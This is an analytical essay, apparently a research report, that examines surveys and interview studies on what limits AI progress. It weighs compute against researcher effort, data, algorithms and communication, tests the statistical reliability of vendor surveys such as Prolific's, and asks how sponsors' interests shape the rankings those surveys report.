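On the other hand, computing may have seemed more important because the imagined cut to it was larger. Respondents imagined researcher effort and funding falling by half, but the price of computing falling 5-fold instead of 20-fold, which would leave computing four times as expensive at the end of the period. AI Impacts chose these numbers because the price then falls about half as far on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal multiples.

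If each halving of the computing a budget can buy leaves the same fraction of progress, r, then two halvings leave r². The median participant in 2022 thought that 40% of progress would remain after two halvings, so r is about 0.63, and a single halving would reduce progress by about 37%. Cheap computing would then rank close to funding (35%) and below datasets and algorithms (50% each).

The gap reaches fourfold only at the end of the period. If prices fell steadily, computing would have been twice as expensive as it really was at the halfway point, and the average gap on a logarithmic scale would also be exactly twofold, which matches the other items well. The right comparison depends on whether participants were thinking about ten years of experiments or about the most capable systems at the end. The fourfold figure matters more for those who credit more of the decade's progress to recent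 large models.

So the survey supports a modest version of the usual view, in which cheap computing mattered most but several other inputs came close. It gives little support to the idea that the number of researchers mattered more than compute. It doesn't settle whether compute was dominant, because nobody asked respondents about the total amount of compute used.

### Answers of 0% and 100%

Many participants in 2023 answered 0%, meaning that less of an input would have made no difference, or 100%, meaning that the field would have made no progress at all. Grace and colleagues saw many more of both answers than they expected for every input, and suspected that some people had misunderstood the question.

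Taken literally, an answer of 100% for researcher effort means that if the field had had 500 researchers over the past decade instead of 1,000 equally good ones, it would have made no progress. More likely, some participants reported how much progress would have remained instead of how much would have been lost. If so, they meant that halving the input would have made no difference, but the survey team would have counted their 100% as a loss of all progress. If one participant in ten made this mistake, the average loss for that input would be ten percentage points too high.

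Some people may prefer round, confident answers. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports a 2018 survey that asked conference attendees for the probability of four near-future events, such as the arrival of highly automated cars. Of 157 experts, 41 gave at least one answer of exactly 0% or 100%, even though such events are never certain. A habit like this would add noise to the AI Impacts results without shifting them in a particular direction, whereas a reversed scale would distort them.

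The October 2025 journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) excluded no answers to this question, because its checks removed impossible numbers, and 0% and 100% are both possible. The team has published the anonymised data, so outsiders can test whether removing the extreme answers changes the order of the inputs.

In the journal version, the fall in computing costs still ranks first, all five inputs still count as substantial, and the warning about misunderstanding remains. But the question now appears in an appendix, and the text no longer lists the lowest-ranked inputs and omits the comment on the common narrative about cheap computing. The paper gives no reason for these changes, and it moves many other results to appendices too, so this isn't a retraction. Still, anyone who cites the survey as evidence against the dominance of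 compute is relying on a sentence from the 2024 preprint that the team left out of the final paper.

### Two earlier surveys

In a 2012 survey, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked which research approaches would contribute most to machines with human-level abilities. Respondents chose cognitive science most often, at about 48%. The list had no general entry for algorithms, only specific kinds. About 42% chose algorithms revealed by computational neuroscience, and about 29% chose evolutionary algorithms, fewer than chose faster hardware. Like CSET's question about the next decade, this one was about the future, and in both surveys something other than compute came first.

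The respondents were unusual, too. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that the survey collected 170 responses from four groups, including the 100 most-cited authors in AI and members of a Greek AI association. More than 40% of responses came from groups interested in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle most of the intellectual tasks people can. The survey took place around the time of AlexNet, whose success drew many researchers to large neural networks. It is a useful record of opinion before the scaling assumption took hold, but weak evidence of what researchers believe now.

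In 2018, Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked randomly chosen attendees at two large AI conferences in Stockholm and a smaller one in Prague on human-level AI to take a survey. They received 164 complete responses, 45 of them from Prague. Near the end of the survey, participants saw OpenAI's chart of training compute, which showed a doubling every 3.5 months, and estimated the chance that the trend would last another five and ten years. They then estimated how much faster AI would progress if every researcher had unlimited compute.

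Just over half of respondents (51.2%) expected progress to at least double in speed if compute were free and unlimited. The survey team described a general consensus that more compute would help. But the figure can also be read more sceptically. If compute were the only bottleneck, removing it should speed up progress enormously, yet nearly half expected less than a doubling.

If a research programme spends five of its ten months waiting for computing jobs to finish, unlimited compute would double its speed, because only the five months spent thinking, writing code and collecting data would remain. A researcher who expected a doubling was therefore attributing about half of the delay to compute, and one who expected less was attributing most of it to something else.

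The survey did not ask matching questions about unlimited data or unlimited skilled colleagues, so it cannot show what that something else was. Participants might have expected either one to help more or less than compute. They had also just seen a chart in which compute and famous AI systems rose together, which may have made compute seem more important. With 164 responses, the margin of error is about eight percentage points, so it isn't clear that a majority of attendees held this view.

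### Whether researchers expect scaling to be enough

The surveys of inputs cover what has helped progress. Researchers have been much more doubtful that more of the same will be enough to reach some distant goal.

In the 2022 NLP Community Metasurvey, Julian Michael, Ari Holtzman and colleagues asked researchers in natural language processing whether they agreed with a strong version of the claim. The statement was that scaling up existing techniques, using the compute and data that could become available this century, would be enough to solve practically any important real-world problem in their field. Participants also predicted how many of their colleagues would agree.

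Only 17% agreed, but participants had predicted that 47% would, so the field believed in scaling much less than its members thought. Researchers who publicly champion scaling often work on the best-known models, which may make their view seem more common than it is. Doubters might also keep quiet if they think they are in a small minority. Grace and colleagues report 327 participants from a target population of 6,323, so the exact percentages may not hold for the whole field, but the small sample alone can't explain a gap of 30 points.

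A similar question from AI Impacts suggests that such misjudgements may be common. In 2023, AI Impacts asked 671 participants how much they thought they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when human-level AI would arrive, and 56% said a moderate amount or a lot. Asking researchers what their colleagues think is therefore a risky way to learn what the field believes.

Doubts about scaling were still widespread three years later, though respondents were asked a different question. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a report on the future of AI research that included a survey of 475 people. In the survey, 76% considered it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI.

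The AAAI respondents judged whether scaling would be sufficient for AGI. That is a stronger claim than the scaling assumption, which concerns the main source of progress, though many readers have taken the result as a rejection of the assumption itself. A researcher could believe that compute has brought most of the progress so far, and will bring most of what comes next, but that AGI also needs one new idea that nobody has had yet. That researcher would put compute first in the AI Impacts survey and join the 76% in the AAAI survey.

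The reverse is also possible. Someone might think that current methods would reach AGI with enough compute, but still expect progress to slow because the field can't afford that much or will run out of useful data first. A single percentage for "belief in scaling" doesn't show these differences.

### Beliefs that later results can test

The clearest test of survey forecasts about scaling comes from a little-remembered 2018 survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues. Its combined forecast gave OpenAI's compute trend, a doubling every 3.5 months, a better than 75% chance of lasting another ten years. That would multiply the compute in the largest training runs by about 20 billion. In the first three years alone, compute should have grown more than 1,200-fold, but it less than doubled, according to the forum post that later revisited the trend.

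One failed forecast doesn't prove the forecasters were careless, because events with a 75% chance fail to happen a quarter of the time. But simple budget arithmetic, which Ryan Carey published the same summer, already counted against the trend continuing. The forecast depended mostly on what companies could afford, while the participants' expertise was in machine learning. Respondents who rank compute as a bottleneck may likewise know their own experiments well but little about the supply of chips or capital.

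Other predictions by AI researchers have been too cautious. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked participants when AI would be able to produce, routinely and without help, new theorems good enough for top mathematics journals. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance within 22 years, or by about 2045. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs that software can check, though OpenAI warned in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that results without such proofs could contain errors. The 22-year forecast now looks much too long, although it left some chance of an earlier date and mathematicians will need time to judge how many of the manuscripts deserve publication.

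Opinion can also change quickly. In the 2016 survey, participants gave even odds that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. In the 2022 survey the date was 2060, and 14 months later it was 2047. The NLP Community Metasurvey came before that 13-year shift, so its 17% may have been out of date by the end of 2023.

The AAAI result is harder to judge, although AI systems have improved a great deal since. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of interactive environments, all of which people can solve. When it came out in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.50%. By September, the ARC Prize Foundation had measured a score of 62.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the foundation's standard test software. The same model scored 99.9% with different software that used OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in its context.

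This is strong evidence against the view that such problems would remain out of reach for years, but weak evidence about scaling, because the score does not show how much of the gain came from compute, data, training methods or human effort. Engineers produced the 37-point difference between the two September results by improving the software around the model, without changing the model itself. Many practitioners say they lack this kind of skilled labor.

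The Epoch Capabilities Index gives a broader picture by combining results from many benchmarks into one scale. The best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch AI found that the index grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, and it has climbed by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Any researcher who expected progress to stall in 2025 was wrong, but the AAAI respondents predicted only that scaling current approaches would fall short of AGI, which is compatible with a rising index. The ARC Prize Foundation does not claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI.

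The meaning of "scaling" has also changed. When Kaplan et al. and Hoffmann et al. published their scaling laws, it meant training larger models on more text. Developers now also use large amounts of compute for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is trained to repeat what earned a reward. They use further compute after training, by leting the model work through a problem at length before it answers. Supporters of scaling can claim both methods as successes, since they turn extra compute into better results. But the methods also needed new techniques and carefully designed tasks, so a sceptic can say that scaling the approaches of 2022 was not enough.

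Each side could therefore look at the same results and conclude that it had been right. The NLP statement refers to "existing" techniques, which ties it to the methods of 2022, but it covers practically every important problem and its deadline is the end of the century, so it could be proved true early but not proved false until then. The AAAI question sets no date, and "current approaches" in early 2025 might or might not include the reinforcement learning that leading developers were already using.

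Answers to the AI Impacts question about inputs are even harder to check, since nobody can rerun the past decade with half as many researchers. Economists can estimate each input's contribution from measured trends, but their estimates depend on assumptions about how well one input can replace another.

A survey could ask questions that later results would settle. For example, it could ask researchers to predict how two models would score on a named benchmark by a given date. The first would be trained with ten times the compute of an existing model, but with the same methods and quality of data. The second would use the existing model's compute and two more years of work on algorithms. The difference between the predictions would show how much each researcher expects from compute relative to algorithms, and a developer that trained both models could show who was right.

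## Company surveys in which cost comes last

Some companies that run surveys also sell things that AI developers might be short of, unlike CSET, AI Impacts and the AAAI. One of them is Prolific, which sells access to people who give human feedback. According to its sales page, *Human feedback for AI applications*, it offers developers more than 200,000 participants, including verified specialists in healthcare and law. Prolific's survey from early 2026 is the source of the claim that clear communication, rather than cost or compute, is the biggest bottleneck in AI development.

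Jasmehr Bhatia, a technical content writer at Prolific, presented the results in two articles in the same week of May 2026. One appeared on Prolific's website. Prolific sponsored the other, *AI has a management problem, not a data problem*, in Business Reporter, and the claim about communication comes from that article's subheading.

### Several questions behind one claim

Prolific surveyed over 320 people at frontier laboratories, Fortune 500 companies and AI start-ups, and kept only the 121 with hands-on involvement in AI systems. About half of them were AI engineers or researchers, and over a fifth ran AI systems in large-scale production. The group also included product managers and business leaders. Bhatia reports answers to five questions.

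| Question | Leading answers | Cost or compute |
|---|---|---|
| Most significant challenges in the respondent's area of AI | Not published | Cost management last, at about one in six |
| Biggest bottleneck in advancing AI safety and alignment | Human feedback 30%, evaluation 24%, theoretical gaps 22% | Compute and resources 15% |
| Main difficulties in working with human contributors | Finding experts and communicating tasks (no percentages) | Cost near the bottom |
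| Human contributions the respondent relies on most | Designing evaluation methods 47%, with expert validation not far behind | No figure |
| Areas of AI likely to grow most in the next 12 months | AI agents and autonomous systems 64% | No figure |

The claim that communication matters more than cost or compute combines results from two different lists. Cost and compute were at the bottom of one, while communication was near the top of the other, which covered only difficulties in working with human contributors. As far as the published text shows, no question offered both compute and communication as answers, so no respondent ranked one above the other. A practitioner who waits months for GPUs could still name communication as the hardest part of working with outside experts.

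Bhatia does not report which general challenge ranked first. The question about general challenges comes closest to measuring what slows a team down overall, and its top answer could have been communication, security, data quality or compute.

The two articles also use the one-in-six figure for cost in answer to different questions. On Prolific's site, it is the share of practitioners who named cost among the challenges "in their area of AI". In Business Reporter, it is the share who named cost as a difficulty in involving people in their AI workflows. About one in six may have named cost in both questions, or one article may be wrong. But Prolific's site places cost only "near the bottom" of the workflow question, whereas the sponsored article places it last.

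Cost means something different in each question. A practitioner asked about involving people in a workflow would probably think of experts' hourly rates, so we could learn nothing from the answer about the price of GPUs. The same practitioner might include the compute bill if asked about challenges in general. The sponsored article opens by listing the compute bill, the annotation budget and the price of expert time as things that do not slow practitioners down. But neither article gives separate figures for these three, and the published option is only "cost" or "cost management".

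Business Reporter's *Bridging the instruction gap* (2026), a press release from June, gives a third version, in which the biggest obstacles to safer and more reliable AI are the quality of human feedback and the ability to measure whether training works. This is closer to the practitioners' answers, because it keeps to safety and names the two leading ones. But it contradicts the title of the article it promotes, which denies that AI has a data problem. The 30% in Prolific's survey covers complaints about data, specifically the quality, consistency and scalability of feedback data.

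Bhatia says the practitioners were "unusually consistent" about what was slowing them down, but 70% of them chose something other than human feedback in the only bottleneck question with published percentages. She also writes that compute is "no longer" where teams are stuck, but she reports only one measurement, which can't show a change over time.

### How much of the ranking could be chance

With 121 respondents, chance alone can reorder a list. Suppose Prolific had drawn the 121 at random from all practitioners of this kind, and that all of them answered the question about safety and alignment. The usual 95% margin of error for a share p in a sample of n people is:

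Margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

For the 30% who named human feedback, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 121), or about 8 percentage points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 38%. For the one in six who named cost, the margin is between 6 and 7 points, which gives a range of about 10% to 23%.

Comparing two answers to the same question takes a slightly different formula, because a person who picks one answer cannot also pick the other. The four published shares add up to 91%, which suggests that each respondent chose only one. The test divides the gap between two shares by the amount that such a gap typically varies from sample to sample:

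z = (p₁ − p₂) / √((p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²) / n)

Statisticians usually treat a gap as reliable when z is above 1.96. Human feedback leads evaluation by 30% to 24%, or about 36 people to 29. Here z is about 0.9, so a second sample could easily put evaluation first. Human feedback leads compute by 30% to 15%, or about 36 people to 18, and z is about 2.5. This gap passes the usual test but would narrowly miss the stricter Bonferroni threshold for comparing all six pairs of answers.

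The results support the claim that more of these practitioners see human feedback than compute as the main bottleneck in safety work. The evidence that compute belongs last of the four is weaker. z is about 1.6 for the comparison with evaluation and about 1.3 for the one with theoretical gaps, so the results don't establish that either is a more common bottleneck than compute.

The margin-of-error formulas account only for random sampling error, and how respondents are recruited can matter more. Suppose that 35% of developers who buy human feedback would name it as the bottleneck, compared with 15% of other developers. A sample that was three-quarters buyers would give 30%, the figure Prolific reported, while one that was a quarter buyers would give 20%. A larger sample recruited in the same way would have a smaller margin of error but the same bias.

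### What Prolific has not published

Neither article explains how Prolific found its respondents. Prolific has not published the questionnaire, the full lists of options, the number of people who answered each question or the rule it used to screen respondents. Bhatia promised a full report later in 2026, with results broken down by type of AI and team experience, but Prolific did not appear to have released it by early December.

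Strict screening is sensible because people have an incentive to take online surveys even when they do not meet the criteria, as one interviewee points out in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*. But Prolific discarded more than six in ten of its respondents, and the effect depends on whether, for example, it kept everyone who trains or runs models or favoured people who manage human feedback. Bhatia ends her article by describing what "our 300+ practitioners" think, although the results come from the 121 who remained.

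Prolific looked for such people in an earlier recruitment drive, though that drive is not known to belong to the same survey. Prolific's *The State of Human Data in AI* (2025) was an open invitation to a questionnaire of about five minutes. The company wrote there that AI systems are "only as trustworthy as the human data beneath them". Another version invited people who manage human feedback and evaluation, as well as vendors of human data. An invitation like this would mostly attract people who already think human data is important. If Prolific recruited differently in 2026, publishing the details would remove this doubt.

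Other organisations publish such details. Epoch AI (2026) polled 2,021 US adults about AI in March 2026 with the polling company Ipsos, using a panel that Ipsos recruits by sampling home addresses. Epoch AI released the full wording of every option and a file of individual answers. Sampling was easier for Epoch AI than for Prolific, because there are lists of home addresses but no complete list of AI practitioners. The lack of such a list excuses an imperfect sample, but it doesn't prevent Prolific from publishing its questions.

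### Surveys by Scale AI, DataRobot and O'Reilly

In spring 2022, Scale AI, which labels training data for AI developers, surveyed practitioners in the United States. It received 2,142 responses and kept 1,374 after removing people who were not involved in AI projects or did not know any stage of the work. In its *AI Readiness Report* (2022), 33% of respondents said data quality was the hardest part of acquiring training data, and 31% said data collection. The other options were analysis, storage and versioning, so the top answer had to be a data problem. Even with this many respondents, a two-point lead could easily be chance (z is again about 0.9).

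Compute appeared only in later questions. When respondents chose the hardest part of deploying and monitoring a model, 38% named deployment, 34% monitoring and 30% optimising compute. The 33% for data quality and the 30% for compute come from separate lists, so they can't be meaningfully compared. VentureBeat nevertheless reported that practitioners considered data quality the most difficult challenge of all. Like Prolific, it treated the top answer in one narrow list as the biggest problem in the field.

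Scale AI also recommended working closely with "annotation partners", meaning companies like itself. As evidence, it reported that 15% of teams with no such engagement took more than three months to get labelled data, compared with 9% of teams that worked closely with a partner. The partners may have saved time, but the type of data could also explain the difference. For example, a hospital team with confidential scans might be unable to send them to an outside company and also slow to label them.

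The next two editions covered budgets, with different results. Scale AI's *2023 AI Readiness Report* (2023) found that companies that considered AI critical to their business felt they had enough budget and executive support but lacked expertise, software and tools. A year later, Scale AI's *AI Readiness Report 2024* (2024) found that insufficient budget was a problem for 54% of organisations, second only to infrastructure and tools that did not meet their needs (61%). More than 48% rated managing compute as very challenging or gave it the highest difficulty rating.

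The 2024 result is hard to reconcile with a general claim that cost is no obstacle. However, "insufficient budget" and "cost management" are different complaints. A manager whose project was never funded has an insufficient budget, while an engineer on a funded project may find its costs easy to manage. Prolific's screening for hands-on work would tend to select people like the engineer.

DataRobot, which sells a platform for building and running AI systems, reported a shortage of tools in *Survey Reveals Only 34% of AI Professionals Feel Fully Equipped* (2024). Of about 700 practitioners and leaders surveyed, 34% were "extremely confident" that they had the tools to meet their goals. The other 66% would include anyone who chose a milder form of confidence, so most respondents may have thought their tools were adequate.

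DataRobot grouped respondents' complaints under four themes. Monitoring came first at 45%, and collaboration came last at 20%. Collaboration here meant handoffs between departments of the same company, so its low ranking doesn't contradict Prolific's result for communication, which was about how hard it is to explain a task to an outside cardiologist or lawyer.

O'Reilly, a publisher of technical books and training, has asked companies what holds back their adoption of AI. In 2020, the most common answer was company culture, at 22%. In 2021, a lack of skilled people or difficulty hiring came first at 19%, followed by a lack of good data at 18%, according to Digitalisation World's *Lack of skills threatens AI progress*. O'Reilly took the change as a sign that companies had become more willing to use AI. That may be right, but the 2021 survey drew nearly three times as many responses, so the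 change could also reflect a different mix of companies. The one-point lead over data is also too small to be strong evidence that skills were the bigger obstacle.

### Whether sponsors find the shortage they supply

In most of these surveys, the finding closely matches what the sponsor sells. A labelling company emphasised data quality, a platform company emphasised tools, and a company that sells training reported a lack of skills. Bright Data, which sells data collected from the web, commissioned a survey of 500 practitioners. *Data for AI 2026* (2026) reports that nearly all organisations needed real-time data. Fullstory, which sells data on how people use websites and apps, surveyed 719 US professionals and called such data the "missing input" in *80% of digital experience pros say AI has increased review workload*. The same page describes engineering capacity as the top bottleneck of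 two years earlier, at 20%, and places data access "closely" behind at 23%, although 23% is the higher figure.

At least one seller of compute found that customers were short of it. In 2023, cnvrg.io, an AI software company owned by the chipmaker Intel, surveyed 430 technology professionals. *The state of Generative AI and Machine Learning at the end of 2023* (2023) reports that infrastructure was the largest barrier to putting language models into use. In Intel's *10% of Organizations Surveyed Launched GenAI Solutions to Production in 2023*, an executive said that adoption should grow with better access to affordable infrastructure, and named two Intel services that provide it.

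Prolific was also describing its customers' shortages before it published the survey. By January 2026, its sales page *Hello MLST Listeners* told developers that they faced a "critical constraint" in finding people with the knowledge to evaluate their models. Around the same time, the company was offering to design evaluation methods for customers, according to its *Product Updates*. In the survey, published later, practitioners named designing evaluation methods as the human contribution they relied on most, and finding experts as one of their two main difficulties. The low rank of cost also helps a seller, because it suggests to potential customers that their competitors are not worried about the price.

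Without being dishonest, a company that sells human feedback will naturally ask several questions about it, survey its contacts, who are likely to use it, and put its most useful result in the headline. Bhatia's interpretation sometimes favours the company more than the answers do. She reports that practitioners struggle to recruit suitable experts, but later in the same article writes that expertise is "increasingly available" and that teams instead lack the infrastructure to use it well. Prolific advertises that kind of infrastructure in *The human intelligence layer for fast-moving AI teams*.

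When a company's survey finds a shortage of what the company sells, the sponsor's interest may explain little of the result, because companies often choose a product that customers are short of. Prolific's chief operating officer says in Sacra's *Jemma White, COO of Prolific, on why humans ensure AI safety* that leading laboratories have built their own pools of annotators or bought stakes in suppliers, but still come to outside companies for second opinions and for kinds of people they lack. A company that handles such requests every day may know more about bad task instructions than an academic who sends out one questionnaire.

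Research by people who were not promoting a feedback service supports part of Prolific's account. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) combines 20 case studies with a survey of 306 practitioners who build AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps. Of the agents in use, 74% depended mainly on people for evaluation, and developers' greatest difficulty was getting agents to behave correctly every time. Human judgement matters to these teams, and Prolific is right that evaluating agents is hard, but the findings do not show that human judgement matters more than compute or that poor communication causes the difficulty.

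Sponsors also find things that don't suit them. Scale AI sells labelled data, but its 2024 survey found that budgets and compute were common problems as well. Concern about cost can suit a sponsor, though, when it is the cost of another company's products. DataRobot and CIO.com surveyed 209 AI leaders about the large cloud companies' tools, and DataRobot's *What AI tools aren’t delivering for AI leaders* reports that 43% were concerned about managing the cost of those tools.

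A sponsor's interest is a stronger reason to doubt a survey's ranking of problems than to doubt that the problems exist. A vendor would gain little by inventing a difficulty its customers did not recognise, so developers probably do struggle to explain specialised tasks to experts. But a vendor has much less reason to learn whether that difficulty outranks problems it cannot solve. Prolific could have found out by asking about compute, communication, finding experts and cost in one question.

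### Barriers to adoption and limits on progress

Most of these companies asked why organisations struggle to use AI, not what delays better models. O'Reilly's question was explicitly about adoption, but the title of the Digitalisation World article includes the word "progress". Only 34% of respondents to Scale AI's 2024 survey were building foundation models, and the other 66% were applying or customising them.

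People who apply existing models have few chances to notice a shortage of training compute. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, 70% of the agents ran on off-the-shelf models that developers steered with written instructions and did not train further. Those developers still depend on chips, but another company bought the chips and trained the model. If a compute shortage delays that company's next model by six months, its customers may never know.

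Prolific's survey is harder to classify. Its question about safety and alignment is about developing AI, and some of its respondents worked at frontier laboratories. But the articles do not report how many of the 121 did, or whether they answered differently from people at companies that only use AI. The question also covers only one part of AI development. A laboratory could be short of good feedback for safety training and also short of compute for making its models more capable.

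Bhatia goes well beyond these answers when she predicts that GPU availability will not constrain the next generation of models. She argues that spending on compute has grown by orders of magnitude in three years, while spending on managing human expertise has grown far more slowly, but she gives no figures for either. Even if she is right about the spending, slow growth could mean that developers have neglected human feedback, or that they can get what they need without spending much more. To tell which, a developer would have to spend more on feedback for one model and more on compute for another, and see which improved more.

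## Interviews and engineering studies on communication and compute

Researchers who don't sell feedback services have found plenty of evidence that poor communication slows down teams that use machine learning. They have found much less evidence that it slows teams down more than a lack of compute does, partly because few of them compared the two. These studies also use "communication" to cover several different problems, such as clients with impossible expectations and annotators with vague instructions.

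Three of the studies come from software engineering and cover people who build products that contain a machine-learning model, such as a scam detector or a nutrition app. A set of interviews published in 2026 covers people closer to the frontier, and compute came up much more often in those interviews.

### Interviews about collaboration

For *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems* (2022), Nahar, Zhou and colleagues interviewed 45 people at 28 organisations for 30 to 60 minutes each. About half worked mainly on machine learning, and nine were software engineers. The team deliberately recruited most interviewees from outside the largest technology companies, which run a minority of recent machine-learning projects.

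The study was about collaboration, and the researchers based their interview guide on passages in 15 papers that might relate to it. They concluded that most of the challenges they found centred on communication, documentation, engineering and process, but this doesn't rank communication above compute. They also set aside some complaints as outside their subject, such as unstable software libraries, which many interviewees wanted to talk about but the paper mentions only in passing. They could have left out complaints about hardware in the same way. The few that remain include a model that had to fit into limited memory, and a disagreement about data that caused a shortage of compute because privacy rules stopped teams from using cloud computing.

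Communication problems began when teams were deciding what to build. One participant described a project manager who wanted to promise a system with no false positives (false alarms), which the participant knew was impossible. Vocabulary also caused trouble, because data scientists may use "performance" to mean a model's accuracy, while many software engineers take it to mean response time. When data scientists handed over their code, some engineers had to rewrite it before they could use it.

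The most common frustrations were about training data, and one closely matches the problem Prolific described of explaining a task to outside contributors. A team gave the same written specification to different labelling companies. Parts of it were unclear, so each company interpreted it in its own way, and the resulting labels disagreed widely. A model trained on a mixture of them would learn from contradictory examples, and extra GPUs wouldn't help the team work out which company had understood the task.

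Participants suggested more precise guidelines, training sessions for annotators and checks on how often annotators agree. But Nahar and colleagues found that teams which hired their own data workers were noticeably more satisfied than teams which had to accept data from colleagues or public sources. One participant in the second group received a spreadsheet with only 50 rows to build a model from. So unclear instructions to annotators were a real problem, but probably a milder one than having no say over the data.

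Better communication would not have solved every problem that looked like a communication problem. One participant asked the team that ran the company's data warehouse for data and got little help, because the project's effect on profits was hard to measure. The warehouse team may have understood the request but had other priorities. *An Exploratory Study of V-Model in Building ML-Enabled Software* (2023) describes a team with one software engineer for every four machine-learning scientists, which left the engineers little time to help. The remedy there is to hire another engineer, and CSET's survey would have counted the problem as a need for staff, though the scientists might call it poor communication.

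### Problems that 188 practitioners named

*Naming the Pain in Machine Learning-Enabled Systems Engineering* (Kalinowski, Mendez and colleagues, 2024) reports 188 complete survey responses from practitioners in 25 countries, collected between January and April 2022. The researchers sent the survey to partner companies and shared it on social media, so the sample reflects where they had contacts. Of the 175 people who named their country, 72 were in Brazil, 31 in Turkey and only two in the United States.

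Respondents could describe, in their own words, up to three problems for each of seven project stages. The researchers then grouped the answers under short labels, or codes. Open questions have an advantage over the fixed options Prolific apparently used, because respondents could mention compute, communication or something the researchers had not thought of.

Respondents also described what most often makes a project fail, meaning that the team never releases a product or the project is cancelled because of disappointing results. The researchers analysed only the problem each person put first, which gave 139 answers. The most common was difficulty understanding the problem, at 22%, followed by data quality at 9% and managing expectations at 7%. Communication and computational constraints each accounted for 1.4%, or two answers.

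The answers about individual stages give larger numbers. The counts below are the published percentages multiplied by the number of answers at each stage.

| Stage | All answers | Communication | Computational constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the problem | 249 | 17 | 4 |
| Collecting data | 246 | 0 | 4 |
| Preparing data | 244 | 0 | 8 |
| Creating and training the model | 244 | 0 | 13 |
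| Evaluating the model | 157 | 0 | 0 |
| Putting the model into use | 138 | 5 | 3 |
| Monitoring the model | 112 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 1,390 | 22 | 35 |

Over the whole project, practitioners named compute more often than communication, although they rarely named either. Communication problems were concentrated at the beginning, when the team was working out what the client wanted, and compute problems peaked during training. The ranking therefore depends on which stage a survey covers, with communication well ahead for requirements and compute ahead for training.

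The result depends heavily on what counts as communication. The researchers coded managing expectations separately, with 29 answers at the first stage. If those count as communication too, the totals become 51 for communication and 35 for compute. The effect is even larger for the causes of failure, where adding problem understanding, managing expectations and faulty requirements to communication raises its share from 1.4% to about 37%, slightly more than all the data problems combined (33%). But some of those answers may not describe poor communication, since a team can talk to its client every day and still misunderstand the problem because the client doesn't understand it either.

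Kalinowski and colleagues' findings therefore support a broad version of the claim about communication, that failing to agree on the goal causes far more projects to fail than a lack of compute does. The findings give little support to Prolific's narrower version about instructing outside experts, since no code for that appears at any stage.

Compute may have come up so rarely because of the kind of work respondents did. About three-quarters of them built systems that sort things into categories, and a similar share built systems that predict numbers. While 60% used neural networks, 56% used decision trees, which can often be trained on an ordinary computer. The survey also closed more than six months before ChatGPT was released.

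### Microsoft's engineers

For *Software Engineering for Machine Learning* (2019), Saleema Amershi, Andrew Begel and colleagues interviewed 14 people at Microsoft, mostly in senior positions. They then sent a questionnaire to 4,195 members of internal mailing lists on AI and machine learning, and 551 replied. Microsoft sells machine-learning tools, so it has some commercial interest in the subject, but the researchers asked the company's own staff about their work.

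Microsoft Research's published questionnaire, *Software Engineering and AI*, includes the open-ended question "What challenges do you and your team face when working with AI?" The researchers sorted the replies into categories and ranked them by how often they came up, separately for each of three groups of respondents with different amounts of AI experience, 308 people in all. The table gives some of the ranks, where 1 is the most common challenge.

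| Challenge | Least experienced | Middle group | Most experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding, collecting, cleaning and managing data | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Education and training | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| Hardware resources | 3 | 8 | 6 |
| Collaboration and working culture | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Specification | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| Scale | 10 | 4 | 3 |

All three experience groups put data first, but they differed on whether hardware or collaboration ranked higher. The least experienced engineers mentioned hardware more often, the middle group mentioned collaboration more often, and the two tied among the most experienced.

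Amershi and colleagues say little about what the collaboration category included. They describe engineers who had to learn to work alongside machine-learning specialists, so it probably covers work between people in different jobs at one company, not instructions to outside annotators. Writing down what a model should do fell under a separate category, specification. If the researchers had combined the two categories, communication might have ranked higher.

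The hardware category may also miss some concerns about compute, because an engineer struggling to run a very large training job could have described the problem as one of scale instead. Scale ranked tenth among the least experienced respondents and third among the most experienced, who mentioned it about three times as often. Microsoft's engineers may also have had easier access to machines than most people in the field, since the company runs a large cloud-computing business.

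All three engineering studies predate the wide use of large language models. The closest later evidence is *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025). Like the earlier product teams, the agent builders in that study mostly struggled to make a model do a particular job.

### Researchers closer to the frontier

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Severin Field, Raymond Douglas and David Krueger interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven participants worked at frontier laboratories, four had previously done so, nine came from academia, three from other companies and two from nonprofit organisations. They included people from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, UC Berkeley, Princeton and Stanford.

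The interviews were about whether AI systems will take over AI research, and what might limit them if they do. Interviewees named possible constraints in sixteen transcripts. They named compute in eleven of these and data in five. Field and colleagues do not report how many of the eleven interviewees who named compute worked at frontier laboratories, so the count can't show that the people closest to the frontier worry most about compute.

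Participants meant different things when they called compute a limit. Some saw it as an engineering problem that companies could solve by building more, while others thought physical limits might prevent AI progress from becoming explosive. Some also worried that only a few companies would have enough compute to take part.

In ten transcripts, interviewees described a shortage of compute inside the companies. A chip being used to answer customers' questions cannot run research at the same time. One former frontier researcher suggested that $100,000 of compute might one day do work worth $1,000,000 in researchers' salaries. If so, a company would lose value by renting out that compute for much less than $1,000,000. Compute can therefore be scarce even in a company with enormous data centres, because each new use competes for the same chips. A product team that can't fit its model into memory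 has a different kind of shortage.

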